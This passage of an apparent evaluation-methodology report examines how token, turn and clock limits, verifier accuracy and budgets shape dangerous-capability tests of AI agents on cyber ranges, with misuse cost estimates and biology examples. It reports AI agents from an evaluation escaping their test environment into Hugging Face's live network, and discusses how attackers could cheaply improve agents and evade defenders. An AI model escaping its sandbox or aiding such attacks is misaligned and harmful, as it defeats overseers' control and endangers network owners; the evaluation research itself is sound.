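The figure of 100,000 runs is rough, because \$10 is the average cost of runs that could end early, not the price of 50 million tokens. But the number is still large at higher costs. At \$60 a run, more than any of AISI's runs cost, \$1 million would pay for over 16,000 runs. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about \$85, so the same budget would pay for nearly 12,000 attempts.

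An attacker inside a victim's network would probably run out of time first. Zhang cites the security company Mandiant, whose investigators found that intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for a week or less in about 42% of cases. If each run takes five hours, an attacker who runs one agent at a time for 14 days completes 67 runs and spends \$670. Using all 100,000 runs in those two weeks would require about 1,500 agents in the same network at once, and that much activity would probably get the attacker caught sooner.

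AISI's cyber ranges don't include defenders who could cut an attack short. UK AISI and CAISI note that The Last Ones, one of these ranges, has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. An agent that needs 100 million tokens to finish the range might be stopped before using that many against a company that monitors its network.

During preparation, by contrast, an attacker can study a copy of the target's software for months without touching the victim. Running 100,000 five-hour runs over 90 days would require about 230 agents working around the clock. That is more than 1,100 runs a day, and up to 55 billion tokens a day if every run reached its limit. A commercial provider would have to overlook all this apparent attack work or mistake it for legitimate security research. The attacker would therefore probably lose access long before running out of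 money.

Nobody can cut off a misuser's access to a model once they have downloaded its weights, so hardware and skill become the main constraints. Zhang puts the price of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, at \$40,000, so \$1 million would buy 25 chips and leave no money for servers to put them in. Renting avoids that upfront cost. Someone also has to keep hundreds of agents running, restart those that get stuck and find the runs that worked. Ten professionals could probably build software to do much of this, but Magic's undergraduate might struggle.

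Money becomes a limit again when a single attempt is very long. At the average price of those Opus runs on the cyber range, about \$0.85 per million tokens, a MirrorCode attempt that used its full 10 billion tokens would cost \$8,500. The graduate researcher couldn't afford one, and \$1 million would buy fewer than 120. Most of today's cyber tests use far shorter runs, so a tester who stops at a few million tokens can't justify that limit by saying an organised attacker couldn't afford more.

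### What \$36 adds

Spending can also improve the agent itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an imagined attacker could improve their agent with eight hours on one H100, or the equivalent, which cost less than \$36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or bring in outside knowledge.

The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model small enough to run on modest hardware. The main test consisted of 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. With a single attempt of up to 20 rounds of commands per task, the agent solved 58% of them on average. Wei and colleagues then tried five ways to spend the compute:

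- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more rounds within an attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own earlier successes
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

Rewriting the instructions was the best method, raising success by more than 40% relative to the starting rate, to at least 81%. The model read its latest failed attempt, added advice to the task description and tried again. This took only one extra step per attempt but worked better than repeating the task unchanged. Extra rounds helped less when the agent got stuck repeating the same command.

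Training on past successes also worked, with surprisingly little data. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 successful runs from a separate set of tasks. Five passes through the data improved its results on the test tasks. After ten passes its solutions had become less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

Part of the 40% gain comes from comparing many attempts with one. That comparison is fair only if the attacker can try again, so Wei and colleagues separate two kinds of target. An attacker who has a program on their own computer can restore it after every failure and try again. Other targets change in response to the attacker's actions, such as a login page that locks after several wrong passwords or a network whose defenders respond to an alert. For these targets, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt, and the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on a practice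 copy.

That preparation takes more compute, because the attacker has to build practice tasks, then train or redesign the agent and test each version. Wei and colleagues conclude that a small budget mainly endangers targets that an attacker can try more than once. A larger budget puts the other targets at greater risk too. At the same rental price, \$1 million would pay for more than 220,000 hours on an H100, or about a hundred chips running continuously for three months. That leaves plenty of compute for preparation, though the attacker would still need to know enough about the victim's systems to build a useful copy.

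The test tasks were easy and the model is now old, so the result is weak evidence of how much \$36 would improve a current model's attack on a hardened network. The result does undermine the assumption that only skilled attackers can improve an agent after its release, because the model wrote its own advice and workflows, and the feedback came from the tasks. Someone would still have to set the process up, but they wouldn't need to know how to solve the tasks.

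Wei and colleagues also explain why criminals might spend far more than \$36. By one estimate, ransomware victims pay attackers more than a billion dollars a year. If each run cost \$10 and one in a thousand succeeded, each success would still cost only \$10,000.

### Two kinds of price fall

"AI is getting cheaper" may mean that the same model costs less to run or that a new model does the same work for less money. These two changes have different consequences for tests for dangerous capabilities.

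If the same model becomes cheaper, a misuser with a fixed budget can buy more tokens per attempt and reach a higher success rate on the curve that evaluators have already measured. The imaginary model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens. A misuser who could afford that many tokens per attempt when the model was released could afford 20 million after a tenfold price cut, which raises the success rate to about 23% on the same curve. For that misuser, the unchanged model now exceeds the developer's 20% threshold.

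A new model can change how much it costs to solve a task. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost \$12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost \$0.28, about 1/45 as much. In another, Opus 4.6 cost \$15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost \$6.12. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

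None of this lowered the price of Opus 4.5 itself. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow cyber suite, but on The Last Ones it got less far than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. A 100-million-token run on that range cost an estimated \$1.19 with V4-Pro and about \$85 with Opus 4.5, but the cheaper run did not get as far. A tester who assumed that the price of every cyber capability had fallen 45-fold would overestimate how many had become cheap.

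A developer can prepare for price cuts to its own model by testing it with a larger budget, but this won't show what a rival's cheap model can do. Cheaper tokens help a person with \$500, or a gang that attacks thousands of companies at once, much more than they help a well-funded group with one target and two weeks before the defenders notice.

### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

Real attacks show that these limits don't keep every misuser to small budgets. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, describes several. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country.

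If those suspicions are right, the August attackers may have had a state's resources behind them. Such a group could spend more than €1 million and keep going for longer than a few months. The 2025 campaign also shows that misusers can use some compute even when the provider monitors its model. The attackers used Anthropic's own model, and did enough with it that the company called the campaign large-scale.

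Booz Allen also includes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's live network. The agents came from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, not from a misuser, and METR found that about 700 of them had joined in. At \$10 a run, 700 runs would cost \$7,000, which is within the budget of RAND's lone professional, but that person could not easily run them without access to the unreleased model.

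## Whether a misuser can tell a correct output from a wrong one

An attacker who can pay for thousands of runs still has to find the ones that worked. If a model produces a working attack once in a hundred attempts and the attacker can't tell it from the other ninety-nine, more attempts mostly add failures to sort through. Extra attempts are dangerous if the attacker can recognise a good output, or if acting on a bad one has so little downside that they can try every output.

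### The chance of at least one success

If *k* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This can be high even when *p* is tiny. For example, 300 attempts with a 1% chance each give about a 95% chance of at least one success. When *p* is small, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000.

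The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt produces a correct output, which researchers call coverage. A misuser also has to identify that output, so they need a verifier, which is some way to tell a correct output from a wrong one, such as a program, an expert or a real-world trial. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached a coverage of 98% when given thousands of attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Without a verifier, taking the model's most common answer to each problem gave the right one only about 43% of the time.

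### Why an imperfect check sets a ceiling

Suppose the misuser has a verifier that accepts every correct output but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, 300 attempts yield about 3 correct outputs and 297 wrong ones, of which about 15 pass the check. The misuser then has about 18 accepted outputs, and about 17% of them are correct. Ten times as many attempts would yield ten times as many correct outputs and ten times as many wrong ones that pass, so the share would still be about 17%.

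More generally, if a verifier accepts correct outputs with probability *τ* and wrong ones with probability *f*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts only make the verifier more likely to accept at least one output. If the misuser picks one accepted output at random, their chance of getting a correct one under Iyengar's formula is 16% after 50 attempts, and it never rises above 17% however many attempts they make.

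For most accepted outputs to be correct, the verifier has to pass wrong outputs less often than the model produces right ones. Suppose a verifier passes every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right a third of the time, 91% of accepted outputs are correct, but if it is right once in a hundred attempts, only about 17% are. A very large inference budget matters most for tasks on which a model rarely succeeds, and those tasks need the most accurate verifier.

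The ceiling applies to someone who has to choose one output and rely on it. A misuser who can try the accepted outputs in practice, one after another, will need about six trials on average to find one that works. Without the verifier they would need about 100, so even a poor check is valuable if they can survive a few failures. If they can't, acting on an output with a 17% chance of working makes sense only if a failure would harm them less than about a fifth as much as a success would benefit them.

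### The original argument and what later work found

The ceiling argument comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. They used the problems' standard tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

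Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the standard tests a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best policy for all four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even though the calculation did not penalize compute use. This happens because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so a program that passes only after many failures probably belongs to a hard task, where most of the programs that pass are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts more often found an answer to be wrong when the model had needed more attempts before that answer passed.

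These results come from old models and small coding tasks, and the low stopping points depend on how much harm a mistake does. A software company has good reason to fear a hidden bug, but a criminal who can test an attack on their own computer loses almost nothing when it fails, so more attempts never leave them worse off.

Iyengar later found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the standard tests more often, from 1.5% of them for a small model called Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues mainly measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, then with those two error rates about 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.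 The strong model does better because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though more of them pass as a share.

Many checks give a score instead of a yes or no, so a misuser can sometimes raise the ceiling by requiring a higher score and using more compute. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that accuracy with very large amounts of compute depends on how the check behaves at its strictest setting. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, a strict enough threshold removes the ceiling. Suppose a stricter version of the 5% check accepts only half of the correct outputs but just 0.1% of the wrong ones. About 83% of accepted outputs are then correct, but the misuser needs about 200 attempts, on average, to get a correct output through the check, instead of 100. Dorner and colleagues also show that two checks can perform alike with small amounts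 of compute and very differently with large amounts.

A misuser can also spend compute on checking outputs. *NOVA* (2026) models this by assuming that a verifier's error rate falls as a power of the compute spent on each candidate. If ten times as much checking cut errors tenfold, the 5% error rate would become 0.5%, and 67% of accepted outputs would be correct. The model is deliberately simple, and how fast errors fall will vary by task.

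### Models that check their own work

A misuser without expertise could ask a model to check the outputs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that models check outputs better when they give finer scores, evaluate each output several times and judge each criterion separately. In its tests on long agent tasks, including medical decisions, better checks led to better choices among candidate outputs.

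Repeating a check helps only if the errors differ from one check to the next. Iyengar used verdicts from eight AI judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53% and left overall success almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidate answers to choose from.

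In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models wrote and checked answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Mistakes by stronger models were harder to detect. Checkers were also less likely to recognise a correct answer when the problem was hard, and on some of the hardest problems a strong checker added little more than a weak one. AI checking may therefore help least with the difficult tasks that matter most in a danger assessment. However, the models tested are well behind today's best, so a developer would have to measure how well its own model can check the hazardous work in question.

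### What feedback is worth to a model

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a reliable check helps a model during a run. In runs with feedback, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had scored. In runs without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved. The table shows how many percentage points success rose after the first submission.

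| Benchmark | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam. It had a small but statistically significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro, and no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded on the other three benchmarks. One likely reason is that models could run code on the software and mathematics tasks, so they could already partly check their answers. HealthBench doesn't fit this explanation, because models had no tools on it, just as they had none on Humanity's Last Exam.

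The figures without feedback overstate what a misuser who cannot check answers could achieve, because they count the best answer from each run even though the misuser may not know which one it is. This matters most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, they tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. In a small pilot, having a model choose among the submissions recovered much of the score lost by not knowing the best answer on some benchmarks.

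The experiment leaves out cyber tasks because AISI's agents received feedback in every run. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where something outside the model already checks the work, such as running code or a formal proof, but less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

### Hacking: instant feedback, but defenders may notice

In hacking, an attacker can often check an output by trying it on the target. A stolen password should open the account, and a working exploit lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. AISI gives testing an exploit as an example of work where extra compute helps most, because the agent can see for itself whether it has succeeded. False positives are generally rare, though they can occur, for example, when defenders set up decoy systems that look like real ones. The formula for the chance of at least one success is therefore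 a good guide to what a large compute budget can achieve.

That formula assumes that a failure leaves the next attempt unaffected. On a live network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If each failure has a probability *d* of getting the attacker shut out for good, their chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)).

This limit has the same form as the ceiling from an imperfect verifier. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 5%, the attacker succeeds about 17% of the time, however many tokens they have left. Reducing *d* to 0.1% through stealth raises that to 91%. Against a well-monitored network, an attacker who cannot practise on a copy may therefore gain more from avoiding detection than from a larger token budget.

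A low success rate per attempt is little reassurance against attackers who don't need any particular target. A criminal who tries the same attack on 300 companies, with a 1% chance of success at each, has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one if the outcomes are independent. The criminal doesn't have to know in advance which attempt will work, and failing at one company need not prevent attacks on the others.

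### Biology and chemistry: slow and costly checks

A written plan for making a biological or chemical weapon gives no comparable signal. Testing one may require a laboratory, materials, practical skill and weeks of waiting. A model can write 300 plans in a day, but hardly anyone could test that many. A program can sometimes predict part of the result quickly, but its predictions may be wrong. Such a program is an imperfect verifier, which limits how much generating more plans can help.

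Imperfect checks can still save laboratory time. Suppose a real trial takes two weeks, the misuser can run only one at a time, and one plan in a hundred would work. Finding a working plan by testing at random would take nearly four years on average. Screening the plans first with the verifier that passes 5% of wrong outputs would reduce this to about six trials, or three months. A larger inference budget would let the misuser generate more plans to screen.

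This calculation assumes that a correct plan always works when the misuser tries it. An unskilled person may spoil a correct plan, and the result may look just like that of a bad one, so practical skill also affects how well the misuser can check outputs. Stroebl and colleagues treat the rejection of correct outputs as a minor problem, because a programmer can simply generate more. In a laboratory, each rejection means another trial. If the misuser carries out correct instructions successfully only one time in five, the average rises from six trials to about thirty, which would take more than a year.

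### Whether novices are protected

In hacking, a novice doesn't need to understand an exploit to see that it has given them access to a system, and an agent can often run that test for them. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that large inference budgets help novices little because they can't tell good outputs from bad.

The argument is stronger for biology, but the evidence is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask it more precise questions. In its laboratory trial, access to models did not improve novices' results on the main measure, though few novices, with or without access, completed that part of the work.

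Novices did much better on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Poor judgement about which answers to trust could be one reason. But the models' higher scores also mean that a novice who copied the model's answer would often have done better than one who tried to improve on it.

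A misuser has little need to check outputs if the model is usually right. If the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, a novice can take the first answer and be right just as often. Being unable to check outputs protects against misuse mainly when the model usually fails, so this protection weakens as models improve. It should last longest for long procedures. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time produces a fully correct procedure only 36% of the time, and a novice who sees only that the procedure failed won't know which step to fix.

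A check at each step would remove much of this difficulty. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A misuser who can check only the end result succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts at the whole task. One who can check every step and repeat those that fail needs only about 20 single-step attempts. Network attacks often allow this because each stage shows whether it worked, and some laboratory procedures also have measurable intermediate results. But the checks have to be accurate. If 90% of the steps that pass are correct, all ten are correct only 35% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* finds that even errors that look harmless can build up in this way and cause standard step-by-step methods to fail badly.

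A novice may also have help from an expert. If the expert needs half an hour to judge each output, judging 300 would take 150 hours, but an automatic check that first cut them to 18 would reduce that to nine. An expert can't foresee every failure that a laboratory trial would reveal, and recruiting one makes the plot more likely to be discovered. Still, a developer who assumes that novices can't check a model's work is also assuming that they have no expert to ask.

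## Limits on steps, tokens and clock time in agent tests

In a test, an agent can finish a long attack only if the evaluator's limits on steps, tokens and clock time are high enough for it to take every step. When a limit ends a run, the evaluator doesn't know what the agent would have done next. A success rate alone doesn't show how many of the failures were runs that a limit cut short.

### What each limit cuts off

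A turn cap limits how many times the agent can act. It most restricts agents that take small steps, because an agent that runs one command per turn uses up its turns sooner than one that puts twenty commands into a script. A token cap most restricts agents that reason at length or carry a long history. A clock limit also counts waiting time. An agent trying to crack a password may wait an hour for a program to finish while using almost no tokens, and a slow server can push a run past its deadline whatever the model does. A spending cap allows more work after prices fall.

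Runs can also have time limits on individual commands. On tasks with tools, McFadyen and colleagues ended any command that ran for more than 180 seconds and returned an error to the model. Under such a limit, a five-minute network scan fails no matter how many tokens the agent has left, unless the agent runs it in the background.

Limits in different units are hard to compare because the conversion rate between them changes during a run. Evaluators usually cap SWE-Bench Pro at between 50 and 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at 473,000 to 16 million tokens. Five times as many turns therefore use about 34 times as many tokens. Most of the increase comes from the model rereading its history. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the history, turn *n* uses about *an* tokens and the whole run about *an*²/2, so a run five times as long uses 25 times as many tokens.

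TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours of clock time, depending on the task, which corresponds to roughly 1 to 7.3 million tokens. The longest time limit is 20 times the shortest but corresponds to only about 8 times as many tokens, probably because many runs end before they reach it.

Readers often can't make this conversion because evaluators don't publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their study's five main benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn cap. Some of those tests may have had no limit, but readers can't tell.

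### Full context windows and compaction

A context window is the most text a model can take in at once. The smallest window among the models McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history each turn, and the model rereads the whole history every time. The window fills after 100 turns, when the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. If the scaffold ends the run there, a 50-million-token cap has no effect, because the run can use only about a fifth of it.

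On a capability curve, this looks like a plateau. Success rises until about 10 million tokens and then stays flat, as it would if the model had reached the limit of its ability. A turn cap or a timeout can produce the same shape. If 250 turns never take more than 16 million tokens, raising the token cap from 20 to 50 million cannot change any result. To find out whether a plateau is false, an evaluator can check which limit ended most of the runs, raise it, and see whether the curve moves.

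Compaction replaces earlier turns with a summary that the model writes, so the context window no longer limits the length of a run. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window. If the summary takes 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the history grows from 10,000 to 130,000 tokens over 60 turns before compaction shrinks it again. The model then processes about 70,000 tokens per turn on average, so a budget of 50 million tokens allows roughly 700 turns. Without compaction, the run would fill a 200,000-token window and end after 100.

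A summary also loses detail. If the model leaves out a password it found at turn 40, or the fact that an exploit has already failed, the agent may use millions of tokens repeating work. Poor compaction can therefore flatten a curve too, so a plateau in a test with compaction still partly reflects the scaffold.

### Failed runs and stopped runs

A run has failed if the agent gives up or settles on a wrong result, but has only been stopped if a limit ends it while the agent is still working. The table shows how runs ended when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. The last column shows what the success rate would be if every run that used up its tokens had eventually succeeded.

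| Benchmark | Solved | Kept repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |

Runs stopped by the token cap hardly affect the SWE-Bench Pro result, but they leave a gap of 13 points between the lower and upper figures on TerminalBench. A developer with a threshold at 75% therefore couldn't tell from the TerminalBench runs whether the model would score above it without the cap. The upper figures hold only for this scaffold, which ended runs that kept repeating an answer.

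Statisticians call a stopped run censored, because all it establishes is that success, if it ever comes, takes more tokens than the run used. Similarly, METR (2026) points out that a person's failure at a task after a given number of hours could be counted as evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR leaves such failures out of its estimates of human task times because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but it acknowledges that counting them this way would make its tasks look longer.

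Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, can also handle censored runs, which a limit stops before the agent succeeds or gives up. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on one task. Within 5 million tokens, the agent succeeds in two runs and gives up in two. Four more runs are on a slow server and hit a time limit at 6 million tokens. Of the other two, one succeeds at 15 million and one reaches the token cap at 20 million.

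Counting every unsuccessful run as a failure gives a success rate of 30%. Dropping the five stopped runs gives 60%, which is too high because it discards the runs that were taking longest. Survival analysis uses each run for as long as it lasted. Half of the runs that continued past 6 million tokens succeeded by 20 million, so survival analysis assumes that half of the four runs on the slow server would have too. This gives five successes in ten, or 50%. The two runs in which the agent gave up still count as failures.

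The estimate is reliable only if the slow server stopped a typical set of runs. It is also very imprecise here because it depends on two runs. If every run has the same token cap, the method adds nothing, since no run continues past it. The evaluator can then report only the success rate within that budget and the share of runs still going when the budget ran out.

### Time horizons

Evaluators often summarise an agent's results as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. In its usual form, the curve is

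*P*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^*β*),

where *h* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%. With *β* at 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

An eight-hour horizon means that an agent is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts eight hours, not that the agent itself works for eight hours. The agent may still be too unreliable for some shorter tasks, since METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But a misuser who can easily retry may accept a success rate far below 50%.

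The human times are themselves uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

### Why a fixed cap removes the longest tasks first

AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each task. The data cover 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. In both sets the relation is a power law,

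tokens needed ≈ *c* × *h*^*γ*,

with *γ* between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

Suppose *γ* is 1 and a task that takes a human an hour takes the model a million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million tokens gives a ten-minute task 15 times the tokens it needs, but makes any task longer than two and a half hours impossible. The model fails all the long tasks and passes many of the short ones, as a weak model would.

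AISI adds a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. These figures rise much faster than the power law predicts, so the rule is useful only as a rough guide to scale. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with *γ* at 1 an hour-long task should take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the rule gives a thousand times as many.

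The fitted exponent may also be somewhat too low, because the data include a long task only if an agent solved it within the limit. AISI's runs stopped at 50 million tokens, so a cyber task that needs 80 million would be missing. Leaving out the long tasks that need the most tokens makes token use appear to grow more slowly with task length than it does.

Newer models can also succeed with far fewer tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved near-perfect scores under the 2.5-million-token cap. Of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, GPT-5.5 fell short on only one. It solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the cap caused its earlier failures, not a lack of ability.

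### How the cap changes the trend

Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate of the frontier 80% cyber time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The higher cap also made the recent trend in time horizons about 60% steeper.

A difference of that size compounds quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated from runs with the low cap that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On a trend 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months. After a year, horizons would be about 6 times as long on the first trend and about 17 times as long on the second. This comparison only illustrates the effect, because AISI's two estimates cover different periods, but a government that planned its cyber defences around the low-cap trend could prepare for much weaker models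 than it will face.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI had to extrapolate its fitted curve beyond the tasks it tested. AISI also used a penalised fit, which prevents extreme estimates when a model solves nearly every task, and the strength of the penalty affects the result.

Twenty times as many tokens lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. Under the power law, the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold if lack of tokens had been the only obstacle, so something else also held the models back.

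### AISI's reasons for keeping a low cap

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, success rates are also too high for AISI to calculate time horizons.

Evaluators have good reason to report results at 2.5 million tokens so that they can be compared, but they don't have to stop runs there. A capability curve drawn from 50-million-token runs includes the score at 2.5 million, as long as the agent behaves the same way under both caps. A long historical series still needs the low cap, because AISI ran the older models with no more than 2.5 million tokens and nobody can extend those runs now.

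Even then, the series tracks only what models can do with relatively few tokens, so it doesn't count an attack that takes a model 30 million tokens to complete.

The second reason shows that the tasks have become too easy. A tight cap makes them harder again, but it doesn't show how a model would handle a longer attack. Harder tasks do, and AISI has been building them. For a danger assessment, the low-cap horizon is the wrong figure to compare with a capability threshold, unless the threshold was written for attackers who can use only that much compute.

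AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A token cap can hide a model's ability to complete a long attack. The Last Ones is a 20-hour attack with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a cap of 10 million, AISI would have recorded no completions.

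According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the range in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The other seven attempts therefore averaged only about 18 steps, not far above the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Counting steps makes stopped runs more informative, because an agent still advancing at step 25 when its tokens run out would probably gain more from a larger budget than one that has spent 60 million tokens stuck at step 10.

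The results at high token budgets come from fewer runs. For Opus 4.5 and two other models, AISI made 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens but only 5 with up to 100 million. Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, that version's performance did level off before the cap.

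The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it, getting stuck in the office-network part of the attack. AISI limited both versions to 100 million tokens, so the gain came from changes to the model rather than a larger budget.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, shows how much a clock limit can matter. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can find and exploit its own way through a company network whose design security experts have reviewed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about \$50.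 GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost \$429.

A ten-hour limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded at least half the time and GPT-6 Astra less than half, although both models solved the range in every run that AISI was able to finish. Even a lone attacker with a few thousand dollars could have afforded either model's typical cost.

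GPT-6 Astra solved the range 11 times, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model's performance. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

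Besides the disabled safeguards, Thesis9 lists several reasons not to read the result as a success rate against real companies. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so in effect they began with a foothold but no login details. A larger budget would not make up for any of these differences.

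### METR's limits and MirrorCode

Unlike AISI in its horizon series, METR in 2025 set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. In February 2026 it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a limit of 32 million tokens, nearly 13 times AISI's low cap. This approach compares models at close to their best instead of at equal cost, but METR points out that it is not well defined if success never levels off.

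MirrorCode, the benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, has much higher limits because its tasks are longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a human engineer weeks to months. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between \$1 and \$10 per task, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.7 spent \$251 rebuilding the bioinformatics toolkit, so a \$10 limit would have stopped it after about 4% of that spending.

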